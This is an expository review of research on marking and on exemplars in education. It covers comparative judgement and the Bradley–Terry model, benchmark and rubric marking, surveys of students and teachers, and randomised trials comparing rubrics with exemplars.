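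The sample is small, and a lecturer who knows the criteria by heart may not mention them. Bloxham reports later research in which some lecturers' experience had merged with the written criteria and others used documents to gain confidence in their grades. She also reports several studies in which lecturers relied on comparing students with each other, although most official guidance is to judge each piece against fixed criteria.

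External examiners, who check other universities' grades, also disagree about the role of criteria. For *Conceptual acrobatics* (2017), Hudson, Bloxham and colleagues interviewed 24 of them, based at 20 British universities, in chemistry, history, psychology and nursing. The examiners' commitment to written criteria varied greatly. Some would not give a mark until they knew more about the assignment's context, while others did not ask. Researchers mostly hold that standards are partly tacit and depend on context, but Hudson and colleagues found that these examiners talked about standards very differently. The researchers suspect that official pressure for transparency may lead academics to distort how they describe their work.

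### Comparative judgement

If markers compare essays anyway, comparison can be the entire method, as it is in comparative judgement. Each marker repeatedly picks the better of two pieces of work instead of giving marks. A statistical model then turns many decisions by several markers into a score for each piece. A harsh marker and a lenient one can produce the same result because only their preferences count.

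In an invented example, markers compare four essays, A, B, C and D. A beats B, B beats C, and A beats D, each in two out of three comparisons. Counting wins would put C and D level, with one win and two losses each, even though D faced A, the strongest essay, and C faced B.

The model that most researchers use, known as Bradley–Terry, takes the opponents into account. It looks for scores that best explain the results, on the assumption that the chance of one essay beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

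chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

A gap of 0.69 gives a chance of two in three, which matches all three sets of results. If the scores average zero, they are as follows.

| Essay | Wins | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0.69 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | −0.69 |

D now ranks level with B. The model also predicts the result of a comparison that no marker made. The gap between A and C is 1.39, so A should beat C four times in five. Because the model can make such predictions, markers do not need to judge every possible pair, which for 100 essays would mean 4,950 comparisons.

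Nine decisions would give very uncertain scores. To measure the uncertainty, researchers usually calculate scale separation reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the pieces rather than error. If the variance of the scores is 4 and the average squared error is 0.8, the reliability is (4 − 0.8) / 4 = 0.8. Researchers can also split the markers into two random groups, score the work separately from each group's decisions, and correlate the results. This measures agreement more directly but underestimates it, because each group supplies only half of the data.

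Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of decisions from education and other fields. They concluded that ten comparisons per piece are generally enough, and that scale separation reliability can be used as a measure of agreement between markers. However, they advised researchers to require a reliability of 0.8 rather than the usual 0.7. An earlier analysis of 49 assessments had found that a reliability of 0.7 required 10 to 14 comparisons per piece, and 0.9 required 26 to 37. Some systems use earlier results to choose the next pair, which is meant to save effort, but Kinnear and colleagues cite evidence that this inflates the reliability figure.

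### Benchmark texts, checklists and overall impressions

A marker can also compare each essay with a fixed set of graded samples, as Hillegas intended. Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh tested this method with 36 Dutch undergraduates who received no training. The students marked persuasive letters that primary-school pupils had written to an invented company about a problem with one of two promotions.

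The researchers randomly assigned the markers to three methods. Holistic markers gave an overall score from 1 to 10 with five written criteria in mind. Analytic markers ticked off 15 features on a checklist, such as a formal salutation. Benchmark markers placed each letter on a scale with sample letters at 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130 points, each with an explanation of its position.

Bouwer and colleagues estimated how reliable a single marker would be on each task. They also estimated how much of the variation in scores came from real differences between pupils, from some markers giving higher scores than others, and from pupils doing better on one task than on the other.

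| Method | Reliability of one marker (candy / Smurfs) | Variation from pupils | Variation from markers | Variation from pupils' uneven results across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 0.48 / 0.60 | 23% | 35% | 10% |
| Benchmark | 0.64 / 0.48 | 33% | 8% | 18% |
| Checklist | 0.64 / 0.54 | 28% | 8% | 27% |

No method was clearly more reliable than the others. Marking with benchmarks was more reliable than marking by overall impression on one task and less reliable on the other, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The number of markers mattered more. If one marker has reliability r, the average of k markers has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so a reliability of 0.48 with one marker rises to 0.65 with two and 0.74 with three.

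The samples had a clearer effect on how high or low markers scored. Differences between markers accounted for 35% of the variation in holistic scores but 8% in benchmark scores, which fits the Newton result that a ladder mainly corrects harshness and leniency. Benchmark scores also reflected differences between pupils more than the other scores did. Bouwer and colleagues estimate that a school would need four tasks and two markers to judge a pupil's general writing ability with benchmarks, and at least three markers with either of the other methods. These estimates are rough because only four to seven markers used each method on each task.

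Another experiment tested the old complaint that one ladder cannot fit every kind of writing. Ten undergraduates marked 120 texts using either the candy letters or the Smurf letters as benchmarks. They agreed about equally well whether the letters they marked were about the same promotion as their benchmarks or the other one. When they marked letters of advice to another pupil, agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.84 in the Smurf group. It fell less in the candy group, and that fall could have been chance. Everyone marked the advice letters last, so tiredness may also have lowered agreement. Even so, Ballou's decision to make a separate ladder for each type of writing looks sensible.

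The 2024 study by Bouwer and colleagues compared benchmarks with comparative judgement, using 183 texts in which Belgian pupils described a school to an alien. Two undergraduates scored every text against five benchmarks. Two other groups of six compared the texts in pairs, one of them after half an hour of training. Reliability was 0.91 for the benchmark pair, 0.82 for the trained group and 0.79 for the untrained group. The researchers standardised each marker's scores before calculating the benchmark figure, so it doesn't reflect differences in harshness. The two methods ranked the texts similarly, with a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark scores and the trained group's scores.

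Each person spent about four hours, so marking with the benchmarks took about eight hours in total, compared with about 24 for each comparative group. However, the benchmark markers bunched their scores around the middle of the scale, as Thomas had done in 1913.

The comparative groups also judged the benchmark texts, so their scores can be used to check the order and spacing of the benchmarks. After the researchers converted the trained group's scores to the same scale, the samples set at 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130 points scored 74, 94, 98, 111 and 121. The order was right, but the gap between the samples labelled low and average shrank from 15 points to 4, so benchmark markers were relying on a difference that other readers hardly noticed.

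Several researchers therefore recommend using both methods. A group of markers first compares pieces of work in pairs to find samples at well-spaced levels, and individual teachers then mark new work against those samples. Hillegas built his scale in a similar way, from the preferences of many judges, although his samples were poorly suited to school work.

### The case for rubrics

A 2007 review by Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby found that rubrics are associated with acceptable reliability when markers also receive training. The checklist, which had 15 specific questions, reduced differences between markers as much as the benchmarks did, even without training. Written criteria can evidently help markers agree if they are specific enough, as Sadler's eye-protector example would suggest, though some of the checklist's questions were as open as whether the arguments were convincing.

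Because the checklist's wording was so specific, a school would need a new one for every assignment, whereas it could reuse benchmarks within the same type of writing. The checklist checked whether the pupil had mentioned the eight points already collected, which is useless for marking a different letter. Its scores also depended more than those of the other two methods on which task the pupil had done.

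Training also complicates the evidence in favour of rubrics. Markers in training typically use the criteria to rate and discuss example texts, so some of the agreement that reviewers credit to rubrics may come from samples. The evidence for benchmarks has a similar problem, because in both of Bouwer's experiments the benchmark texts came with written explanations based on the criteria that the other markers received. Those other markers either used the written criteria alone or used them while comparing texts, and no marker used samples without an explanation.

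Rubrics can also show students where a text is weak by scoring features such as structure and style separately, but only if markers judge each feature on its own. Bouwer and colleagues cite research in which markers thought aloud while using detailed rubrics and let their overall impression determine the scores for individual features, especially ideas and structure.

### Agreement between markers and learning by students

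A method can make markers agree without making their marks accurate. For example, markers who all rewarded length would be highly reliable. The high correlations between methods offer some reassurance, but the methods could share a bias. Thomas doubted that uniform judgement was desirable, since a pupil may benefit when one teacher encourages a quality of style that the next discourages.

Marking and teaching also need different information. William Allan Neilson, the president of the New England English teachers' association, objected to the Hillegas scale in 1913, arguing that rough totals are no guide for teaching. Sadler thought grades were too condensed for students to act on, and comparative judgement scores have the same limitation.

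The markers in Bouwer's experiments were university students judging letters and descriptions by primary-school children, so they could presumably already write better than the best benchmark. They needed the samples only to find out where the levels lay. A pupil learning from exemplars, whose own letter would score 85, has to see what makes the 115-point letter better and then write something like it. Agreement among markers on both scores is no evidence that the pupil can do either.

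## What students and teachers report, and what course evaluations found

Researchers have mostly studied whether exemplars help students by asking students and teachers for their opinions, and almost all of them are positive. Fewer researchers have compared the marks of students who took part in an exemplar exercise with those of students who did not. It is much harder to tell from this research whether students' work improved and, if it did, whether exemplars were the reason.

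### What students say

In *From copying to learning*, Handley and Williams (2011) studied annotated exemplars that students could read online. According to Grainger, Heck and Carey, most students in the cohort of 400 welcomed the exemplars, mainly as a guide to structure, layout and what the teacher expected. Some wanted to match or beat the work they had read, and some asked for examples of poor assignments as well. However, students took little part in the online discussion of the exemplars.

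Bell, Mladenovic and Price (2013) asked students about marking guides, descriptions of each grade and annotated exemplars. The students used the exemplars heavily, but Grainger and colleagues note that eleven students found the materials, especially the annotated exemplars, too detailed and prescriptive. When notes explain exactly what earned credit, students can easily read them as instructions.

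Hendry, Armstrong and Bromberger's study of a first-year law course used three essays, graded fail, credit and distinction. To and Carless report in *Making productive use of exemplars* (2015) that the essays dealt with a different legal issue from the students' own assignment. The class with the teacher-led discussion earned the highest marks and was also the most positive about the exercise. In later studies by Hendry, students again said they valued hearing a teacher explain the grades.

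Students' opinions of exemplars don't always match their marks. Grainger and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Carter and others in which students thought exemplars had helped them but their performance did not improve. They also cite a 2012 study by Newlyn and others that found no significant effect, good or bad, over four years.

The survey by Grainger and colleagues shows some of the difficulties with asking students. Only 72 of the roughly 300 students with online access to the essays answered. Of these, 95% agreed that exemplars would help them understand what an assignment required. Most said they had opened the essays two to four times, and they valued having a range of grades, with and without annotations. But some answers were contradictory, since every respondent claimed to have opened the exemplars and one in five said they had no time to do so. The 228 or so students who did not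 reply may also have been less enthusiastic, because those who ignored the essays had little reason to fill in a survey about them.

To and Carless asked about particular classroom activities, which makes the answers more informative. Their participants were To's first-year business students at a post-secondary college in Hong Kong, who had to write a 500-word argumentative essay. In the first year of the study, 69 students in three classes compared a good essay with a weak one in small groups, and To then led a class discussion. The next year, 68 new students also worked out in their groups how to improve the weak essay, and they gave presentations instead of having a discussion led by To.

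Students answered open questions such as "What do you think of peer discussion of the two sample essays?", and To counted the themes in their answers. In the first year, 43% wrote that talking to classmates clarified concepts, and 49% that the teacher's discussion helped them understand the task. The percentages for that year fit whole numbers of students if 49 people answered, so about 20 of the 69 probably left these questions blank. Only 4% complained of too much teacher talk, although To and a colleague who observed the lessons both thought this was a problem. Students answering an open question mention whatever comes to mind, so those who did not complain were not necessarily satisfied.

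One student said in an interview that they had believed an A meant perfect grammar and a varied vocabulary. After the discussion, the student understood that an essay also needed an introduction that draws the reader in, and examples and statistics as evidence. The student's idea of the standard had moved closer to the teacher's, which is the change Sadler hoped exemplars would bring about. Another student thought that rewriting the weak essay was good practice but said, "I still make mistakes in my own work", and wanted the teacher's comments on their own essay instead. A third doubted whether classmates could judge essays while still learning to write them.

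To and Carless did not compare marks. To was also the students' teacher and analysed their answers herself, so the students may have been polite and she may have read them kindly.

### What teachers say

Hawe and colleagues surveyed lecturers in the education and social work faculty at the University of Auckland. Forty-four replied, about 38% of those invited, and 38 of the 44 used exemplars. Lecturers who never use exemplars were probably less likely to reply, so the results may overstate the faculty's enthusiasm. The lecturers rated a series of statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree).

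| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Using exemplars means students can see what quality work looks like | 1.66 |
| Discussion of what makes good work is an essential part of using exemplars | 1.74 |
| Using exemplars improves the quality of students' work | 2.18 |
| Students can make sound judgements about the quality of a piece of work | 2.43 |
| Exemplars should illustrate a range of achievement | 2.50 |
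| Only high-quality exemplars should be used | 3.39 |
| Using exemplars results in students copying them | 3.50 |

The lecturers were more certain that exemplars show students what good work looks like than that exemplars improve students' own work. They only slightly favoured showing exemplars of varying quality, although Sadler and most researchers recommend it.

Hawe and colleagues interviewed 14 lecturers, who used exemplars to clarify the task, help students understand quality, and build motivation and confidence. The lecturers seemed to expect students to apply what they had learned to their own work, but did not mention using exemplars to teach students to monitor themselves as they wrote. The researchers also watched three of the lecturers teach, and concluded that lecturers tended to use parts of exemplars instead of whole pieces and to discuss quality one criterion at a time. Students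 taught this way may learn to recognise a good introduction or good referencing but get little practice at judging a whole essay.

### Three ways of using exemplars in class

What teachers say about exemplars may differ from what they do in class. Smyth and Carless interviewed and observed twelve Hong Kong teachers, all of whom said that discussing exemplars was important. But in nine of the classes, the teacher controlled the discussion with closed questions that called for short answers.

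Six teachers took a structured approach, treating the exemplar as a guide or model and deciding in advance what students should notice. Anika, for instance, divided her class into four groups and had each one search a sample for a single feature: hedging (words such as "may" that soften a claim), arguments, reporting verbs or citations. She then collected the answers. Students taught this way know what they are supposed to learn but are unlikely to learn much else.

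Another four used guided discovery, in which the exemplar is meant to open up possibilities and the teacher mostly keeps the official criteria in the background. Felicity gave her students ten minutes to read a literature review, then had them grade it and defend the grade to their classmates. When she asked how to assess its sources, one student suggested counting them. Felicity agreed that quantity mattered and asked what else did, and another student suggested checking whether each source was trustworthy. The students worked this out themselves, but the teacher-led discussion lasted only five minutes, and they had only one text, so they could not compare levels of quality.

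Only Bethany and Eddie took a dialogic approach, in which students and teacher work out together what makes the writing good. Eddie's engineering students wrote their own checklists and used them to evaluate report introductions. One student liked a sentence about a project's goals but thought it was not specific enough. Eddie asked how to make it more specific, and the student suggested adding data. The student had to judge the sentence, explain the judgement and suggest a fix, which students don't have to do when they are asked to find the citations.

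Eddie's class was also the only one in which the exemplars varied in quality. He fitted them into ordinary class time by using four excerpts of about 100 words each. Howard and Lawrence both told the researchers that weaker examples would be useful, but both used only published texts in the observed class. Short excerpts are one way to deal with the shortage of time, although they cannot show how the parts of a whole report fit together.

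Smyth and Carless think the dialogic approach has the most potential because students practise making judgements and the teacher can respond to them immediately. They acknowledge that it takes more skill and time. Their preference rests mainly on theory, since they observed one lesson per teacher and did not study what the students wrote afterwards.

A teacher who runs an open discussion still has to decide how much to tell students. In the class of nine trainee science teachers that Carless and Chan studied, students disagreed about whether a reflective essay could contain a table. Chan, who taught the class, asked for their reasons and restated their views. He waited until the end to say that a table is acceptable if it advances the argument. One student, Wallace, wrote afterwards that this contradicted his earlier belief that tables did not belong in essays.

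Chan also chose not to end the lesson with a summary of what makes a good reflective essay, because he thought students would work it out by reflecting on the discussion. Carless, who was observing, was convinced at the time that Chan should have given one, but became less sure after hearing from the students, who were about evenly split. One worried that too much guidance makes students follow the teacher's format. Another, Amy, said that "sometimes we need to be told what a good essay should be like". Most of the teachers in the wider project favoured a summary.

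Sadler's theory gives Amy some support. Students have to find out at some point whether their judgements match the teacher's if they are to acquire roughly the same concept of the standard. Carless and Chan did not compare essays written with and without a summary, so their study cannot show which ending leads to better work.

### The Oxford Brookes workshops

The best-known comparison of marks comes from the business school at Oxford Brookes University in Britain. In the late 1990s, the school introduced a grid of 35 criteria with a written definition of each grade, partly to establish common standards. Tutors then applied the same definitions to a first-year course and a master's course without apparent difficulty, as one would expect from Sadler's account of elastic words. Students thought the grid was well conceived but of limited use without explanations, exemplars and discussion.

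*Improving students' learning by developing their understanding of assessment criteria and processes* (Rust, Price and O'Donovan, 2003) describes a workshop for a first-year course with about 300 students. A week before the workshop, every student received a mark sheet with the criteria and two sample assignments, one excellent and one a borderline pass. They were supposed to mark both samples at home. In the 90-minute workshop, small groups compared their grades, the tutor explained each criterion, and the groups reconsidered their grades. The tutor then handed out marked and annotated copies and explained the official grades. Students submitted their own coursework three weeks later.

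The workshop was voluntary, and about half of the students attended. Rust and colleagues ran it with two successive cohorts and compared the average marks, out of 100, of those who attended and those who did not. The coursework markers did not know who had attended.

| Cohort | Coursework | Attended | Did not attend | Difference | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Another course, before the workshop | 58.6 | 57.8 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
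| First | The workshop course | 59.8 | 54.1 | 5.7 | 0.60 |
| First | A similar task a year later | 57.9 | 51.3 | 6.6 | 0.55 |
| Second | Another course, before the workshop | 58.7 | 55.8 | 2.9 | 0.31 |
| Second | The workshop course | 59.9 | 52.9 | 7.0 | 0.69 |

A gap of six or seven marks is large for a single workshop, and students who chose to attend may simply have been better or more diligent. Rust and colleagues checked for this by comparing marks from before the workshop, and found no statistically significant differences. But a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two groups are alike, and in the second cohort the earlier gap was already 2.9 marks. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves about 4.9 marks in the first cohort and 4.1 in the second. These figures are rough because, judging by the statistics, the earlier comparison seems to have covered only 193 of 294 students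 in the first cohort and 135 of 321 in the second.

Earlier marks also don't measure how much a student cared about this assignment. Someone who spends 90 minutes preparing for it probably cares more than someone who does not, and may start earlier and read more. The gap a year later could come from lasting learning or from a continuing difference in diligence.

The students who attended also received more teaching, including a tutor's explanation of the criteria for the assignment they were about to write. A session of the same length without samples might have helped them too. Rust and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which part of the process had the greatest effect.

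The comparison cannot show whether exemplars are better than no exemplars, because students in both groups received the two samples in advance, and Rust and colleagues assume that the annotated copies circulated widely afterwards. If the workshop did cause the gap, marking and discussing the samples with a tutor helped students more than merely having them. The law course study, in which every class had the same three essays, also suggests this.

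The mark sheets that students filled in at home also bear on Sadler's claim that people are better at comparing two pieces of work than at remembering an absolute level. Almost all of the 116 students in the first cohort who handed in sheets could tell which sample was better. But only 29% matched the tutors' A for the excellent sample, while 75% matched their C for the borderline pass. After the workshop discussion, 8 of the 39 groups moved closer to the tutors' grades and none moved away.

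Rust and colleagues also tested whether the workshop made students better at judging their own work, as it should have if it taught them the standard. In the second cohort, most students submitted a grade for their own assignment. Of those who attended the workshop, 39% chose the same grade as the tutor, compared with 45% of those who did not. Attendees were less likely to overestimate their work by two or more grades (8.5% against 17%) but more likely to underestimate it (34% against 17%).

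Rust and colleagues suggest that seeing very good work made students more critical of their own. A simpler explanation may be that the workshop improved students' work without improving their judgement of it, perhaps by making clear what the assignment required. The students who attended received higher marks from their tutors, so if both groups had given themselves similar grades, those who attended would have looked more modest without judging any differently.

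### Posters and marked samples in other courses

A series of studies of first-year biology students in Britain also distinguishes judging work from producing it. Merry and Orsmond describe the studies in Orsmond's *Self- and Peer-Assessment*. Students made scientific posters, then marked their own and each other's. In the early studies, their overall grades agreed fairly well with the tutors', but their marks on particular criteria differed. Students were too generous about whether a poster was "visually effective" and too harsh about whether it had a "clear and justified conclusion", so some had apparently written good conclusions without realising it.

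The researchers then let students write the criteria themselves, expecting them to understand their own words better. This did not bring their grades closer to the tutors'. Some groups of students marked higher than the tutors on every criterion and others marked lower. Merry and Orsmond suggest that students and tutors may have agreed about what "self-explanatory" meant (the criterion) but disagreed about how self-explanatory a poster had to be to earn a particular grade (the standard).

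Orsmond, Merry and Reiling (2002) had students discuss and mark a previous cohort's posters before making their own. This largely removed the discrepancies between students' and tutors' grades, as one would expect if written criteria name the features that matter and samples show the level of quality. But the comparison is with earlier studies, so differences between the classes may account for some of the change. Merry and Orsmond add that exemplars may not help students make posters, even though students said the exemplars had helped them learn.

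In *Feed-forward assessment, exemplars and peer marking* (2012), Wimshurst and Manning looked directly at the quality of students' work. They asked students to mark pieces by former students before completing a complex assignment of their own. "Feed-forward" means guidance that students receive in time to use it. In the researchers' statistical model, the exercise accounted for a large improvement in results, and students at all levels of ability improved. But the researchers did not assign students at random, so differences they did not measure could explain some of the improvement.

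Most of the students judged the levels of the samples accurately and came to better understand coherence and integration, which are among the hardest criteria to explain in words. They had more trouble seeing that excellent work can be produced in different ways. Sadler wanted several pieces at each grade to overcome this difficulty.

### A review of 40 studies

Despite its criticisms of study designs, *A systematic review of the educational uses and effects of exemplars* (To, Panadero and Carless, 2022) found evidence that exemplars can improve students' performance and their ability to regulate their own learning. This evidence concerns exemplars used with other methods. The Oxford Brookes workshop, a typical case, combined samples, a grid of criteria, practice marking, group discussion and a tutor's explanation. The course studies cannot show which of these parts matter. A teacher who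 can use them all may not need to know, but anyone who can provide only one or two does.

To and colleagues also recommend that researchers study more closely how students actually use exemplars, for example by asking them to keep diaries or think aloud. Surveys and marks leave out what students do between reading a sample and finishing an assignment. A student might reread it at every stage, borrow its headings, or never look at it again.

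Their main advice to teachers is to have students write a draft before they see any exemplars. Students can then compare their work with the samples and improve it without waiting for a teacher's comments. In Sadler's terms, students with a draft already have something to compare with the standard, whereas students who read the samples first have to remember what they saw until they start writing. Bethany, one of the twelve Hong Kong teachers, already worked this way, but the Oxford Brookes students saw their samples four weeks before they had to submit. Drafting first could also make copying less tempting, because students have already made their own choices about content and structure. However, a student who has misunderstood the task may work for hours on a draft and then have to start again. Only experiments that vary the order can show whether the benefits outweigh this risk.

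## Randomised trials that compare rubrics with exemplars

A few researchers have randomly assigned students to receive a rubric, exemplars or both, to separate the effect of exemplars from that of the rubrics that usually accompany them. In the two trials that directly compared a rubric alone with the combination, students improved more with the rubric alone, contrary to Sadler's early view that the two work best together.

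### One proposal and three kinds of help

Lipnevich, McCallen and colleagues (2013), in *Mind the gap!*, studied 100 second-year students on child development courses at three campuses of an American university. Each student chose a topic, wrote a research proposal of two to three pages and submitted a draft. The instructors then emailed each student a rubric, three exemplars, or both, according to a random draw within each class. Students received no comments or marks on their drafts. They had five days to revise, and the draft did not count towards the course grade.

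The rubric had ten criteria, including study design, participants, implications for families, format and grammar. Each criterion had three described levels worth one, two or three points, so the maximum score was 30. The researchers wrote three exemplars to match the rubric. All three proposed the same study, which asked whether children with special needs do better in separate or ordinary classrooms. Each exemplar carried a label with its level and score: excellent (30 points), average (18 to 22) or weak (under 10). The exemplars had no notes explaining the scores.

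Every student had received a list of the criteria with the assignment, but not the descriptions of the levels. The trial therefore compares two ways of conveying a standard to people who already know the criteria. Two of the researchers used the rubric to mark both drafts, and their marks agreed closely.

| Group | Students | First draft (out of 30) | Revised draft | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 36 | 18.9 | 24.6 | 5.7 |
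| Exemplars | 32 | 19.0 | 22.9 | 3.9 |
| Both | 32 | 18.7 | 22.3 | 3.6 |

The rubric group did significantly better than each of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Lipnevich and colleagues report effect sizes of 1.54 for the rubric group and 1.04 for the other two, but these compare each group with its own first drafts and so include the effect of having another five days. The difference between the rubric and exemplar groups on the revised drafts was smaller, with a d of about 0.4 (1.7 points, with a standard deviation of about 4).

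With groups of this size, that d is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about zero to 0.9. The researchers' own test is more sensitive because it accounts for the first drafts. They report that differences this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but their test statistic (F = 4.0) corresponds to about 2%.

Lipnevich and colleagues had planned a group that would revise without any help, but the university's ethics board refused permission. They point to an earlier experiment by Lipnevich and Smith, in which students who revised an essay without feedback hardly improved. That result partly makes up for the missing group, but students in the proposal trial knew that only a later draft would count, and they told the researchers that they often lack time to edit. Some might have improved just because they had a second deadline. Without a group that revised without help,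 the trial can show that the rubric helped more than the exemplars, but not how much the exemplars helped, if at all.

### What the students did with the exemplars

After the trial, the instructors asked students how they had used the materials. Everyone in the exemplar group said they had ignored the weak and average proposals. "Why waste time on weak ones?" one asked. Another found it "really easy" to make their proposal look like the sample. Most students who received both the rubric and the exemplars also relied on the excellent proposal and only glanced at the others. So most students used the set as a model answer, although the researchers had supplied exemplars of contrasting quality.

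These students missed much of what the set could have taught them, because the average proposal is largely the excellent one with parts removed. Both propose an experiment, but only the excellent one says that children will be randomly assigned to classrooms and explains why an experiment can show cause. Both plan to follow 50 children from age seven to ten, but only the excellent one specifies equal numbers of boys and girls and a mix of ethnic and economic backgrounds. Students could not tell from the excellent proposal alone which sentences earned the extra points. By comparing it with the average one, they could have worked out several of the rubric's top-level descriptions.

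The excellent proposal also contains slips such as "6 month later", although the rubric requires correct grammar and the label gives the proposal full marks. The researchers may have wanted the samples to look like student work, but a student who trusted the label would have learned that such slips do not lose marks.

Students in the rubric group described working differently. One went through the proposal "line by line, point by point" to make sure it met each requirement. Students in this group still wished they had also received an example, and students who had both tools generally preferred the exemplar, even though it had helped less than the rubric. This is another reason to be cautious about surveys in which students praise exemplars.

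### The comparison with a control group

Unlike the first trial, a later one included an untreated group. *Unraveling the effects of rubrics and exemplars on student writing performance* (Lipnevich, Panadero and Calistro, 2022) randomly assigned 206 students in American grades nine and ten to receive a rubric, exemplars, both or neither. Teachers first discussed the criteria with all the students, but not the rubric's descriptions of each level. Students then wrote an essay and revised it using whatever their group had received.

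The teachers then showed the groups that had rubrics or exemplars how to use them to assess and improve their own work. Everyone wrote a second essay and revised it as they had the first. Students in the exemplar group therefore used exemplars once before instruction and once after it.

Students with the rubric benefited most, closely followed by those with exemplars and then those with both. The order varied somewhat across the three outcomes measured. Ferlazzo, a teacher who summarised the full article on an education blog, describes the rubric's advantage over exemplars as slight and says that each worked better than telling students to try their best.

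Some of the gains over the control group were very large. *Using rubrics for formative purposes* (Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues, 2025) lists six effect sizes from this trial, ranging from 0.92 to 1.62. The paper treats these as effects of rubrics, so they presumably describe students who had a rubric, alone or with exemplars. The control students also revised their essays, so extra time cannot explain these differences.

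After the training, the exemplar group showed the largest improvement in how well it used its tool. Students may find it fairly obvious how to use a rubric because they can read a description and look for that feature in their own draft. With an exemplar, they first have to work out which features matter. If so, part of the rubric's lead comes from students not knowing how to use exemplars, and teaching can reduce it. The results of the 2013 trial, in which students received exemplars by email without instruction, would then understate what exemplars can do.

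Ferlazzo objects that the trial introduced both tools only after the first draft, whereas teachers normally explain what counts as success before students start. However, the students did know the criteria beforehand, and To and colleagues recommend showing exemplars only after a first draft. Still, the trial tested only how well the tools help students check a finished draft. A rubric may be more useful for that, and an exemplar for planning a draft.

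### Trials that do not favour the rubric

Rubrics have not outperformed exemplars in every trial. In *Teacher feedback, rubrics, and annotated exemplars* (Tomazin, Bentenuto and colleagues, 2026), 71 master's students of clinical psychology in Italy wrote an assignment in class. Each student then revised it in class with a rubric, annotated exemplars or a teacher's comments, assigned at random. The three groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.654).

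Tomazin and colleagues suggest that rubrics and annotated exemplars can improve work about as much as teacher feedback does, but their trial is too small to establish this. With about 24 students in each group, a measured difference of zero between two groups would be compatible with a true d of more than 0.5 in either direction, which includes the advantage that the rubric had in 2013. No group revised without help, so even if the three forms of help had equal effects, those effects could have been zero. The exemplars in this trial had notes, unlike those in the earlier American trials. An annotated exemplar gives some of the information a rubric gives, so one would expect a smaller gap between the two.

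A study that Downes, a Canadian education writer, summarised on his website points the other way. Its 113 psychology students compared their work with exemplars or with assessment criteria and wrote themselves feedback. They commented more on process after comparing with exemplars and more on the task itself after comparing with criteria, and their final grades were better after the exemplar comparisons. Downes warns against generalising from the sample, but what students do with an exemplar may matter more than whether they have one. These students had to write down what they learned from the comparison, while most of those in the 2013 trial just worked from the best sample.

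### Rubric and exemplar together in German schools

The largest of these projects tested rubrics and exemplars only together. Its participants were Year 9 students, about 15 years old, learning English at comprehensive schools in disadvantaged areas of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany. In *How to support at-risk writers*, Peltzer, Lira Lorca and colleagues (2025) analysed essays by 202 of these students.

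Two of the researchers taught every group the same unit on argumentative writing, which took 4.5 hours over four sessions. Students wrote an essay on whether student exchanges are worth the trouble, revised it in the next session, wrote another on whether students should take a preparatory class before going abroad, and revised that too. They had 15 minutes to write and 20 minutes to revise. Chance determined what they had in front of them while revising:

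- a rubric and an exemplar (55 students);
- comments in the margins of their own essay (55 students);
- the rubric, the exemplar and the comments (42 students);
- only what they had learned in the unit (50 students).

The rubric listed twelve elements of an argumentative essay, such as a thesis statement, a counterargument, a rebuttal, support for each argument and a closing sentence. For each student, the researchers ticked "yes", "partly" or "not yet" beside each element. The exemplar was an ideal essay of 210 or 243 words on the topic the student was revising. Abbreviations in brackets, such as "TH" for the thesis statement, showed where each element appeared. Students also did an exercise in which they found the rubric's elements in an exemplar.

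The researchers marked each essay out of 24, giving up to two points for each of the same twelve elements. They split the students at the median score of an English writing test taken beforehand, into 101 weaker and 101 stronger writers. The weaker half had averaged less than 15% of the maximum on that test.

| Students revised with | Weaker writers: first essay to last revision | Gain | Stronger writers: first essay to last revision | Gain |
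|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric and exemplar | 6.3 to 15.0 | 8.7 | 8.8 to 18.2 | 9.4 |
| Comments | 6.6 to 10.6 | 4.0 | 9.5 to 14.4 | 4.9 |
| Rubric, exemplar and comments | 6.7 to 11.6 | 4.8 | 9.1 to 16.9 | 7.7 |
| The unit only | 5.3 to 10.0 | 4.7 | 10.4 to 14.5 | 4.0 |

(The published table appears to swap the headings of the last two groups. The group sizes and the differences reported in the text show which is which.)

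Weaker writers who received the rubric and exemplar gained almost twice as much as those who received only the unit. Weaker writers who also received comments gained no more than the unit-only group, so adding comments seems to have cancelled the benefit. Stronger writers who received the rubric, exemplar and comments gained more than the unit-only group, but less than those who received just the rubric and exemplar.

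Peltzer and colleagues conclude that the rubric and exemplar particularly benefit weaker writers. The scores support a more modest claim, that weaker writers benefited from this form of help and from no other. Compared with the unit alone, the rubric and exemplar added about four points for weaker writers and five for stronger ones. The statistical test averaged all four pieces of writing and found a significant advantage only among the weaker writers. But among the stronger writers, the unit-only group started 1.7 points ahead of the group with the rubric and exemplar, so the average hides some of the progress that second group made. The evidence that comments cancelled the gain is also thin, since it comes from 19 weaker writers.

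The second essay is a better measure of learning than the revisions, because students wrote it before anyone had assessed it. Weaker writers who had revised their first essay with the rubric and exemplar scored 11.0 on the new one, compared with 7.6 for the unit-only group. *Effects of Feedback on Deep-Level Features of Argumentative Writing over Multiple Drafts* (Peltzer, Lira Lorca and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across all 202 students, the group with the rubric and exemplar outperformed the unit-only group on this essay. After the final revision, the rubric-and-exemplar group was also ahead of the group with comments. It made the most progress on rebuttals. The two essay topics were similar, so this shows transfer only to a similar task, but the proposal trial had no new task.

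### Why the German trial cannot isolate the exemplar

No group in Germany received only the exemplar or only the rubric, so the benefit could have come from either or from the combination. Besides describing levels of quality, the rubric showed students which elements their own essay lacked, because a researcher had ticked the boxes, whereas American students had to judge that for themselves. In Sadler's terms, the researchers compared the work with the standard for the student. The feedback sheet also had a small space for corrected language errors.

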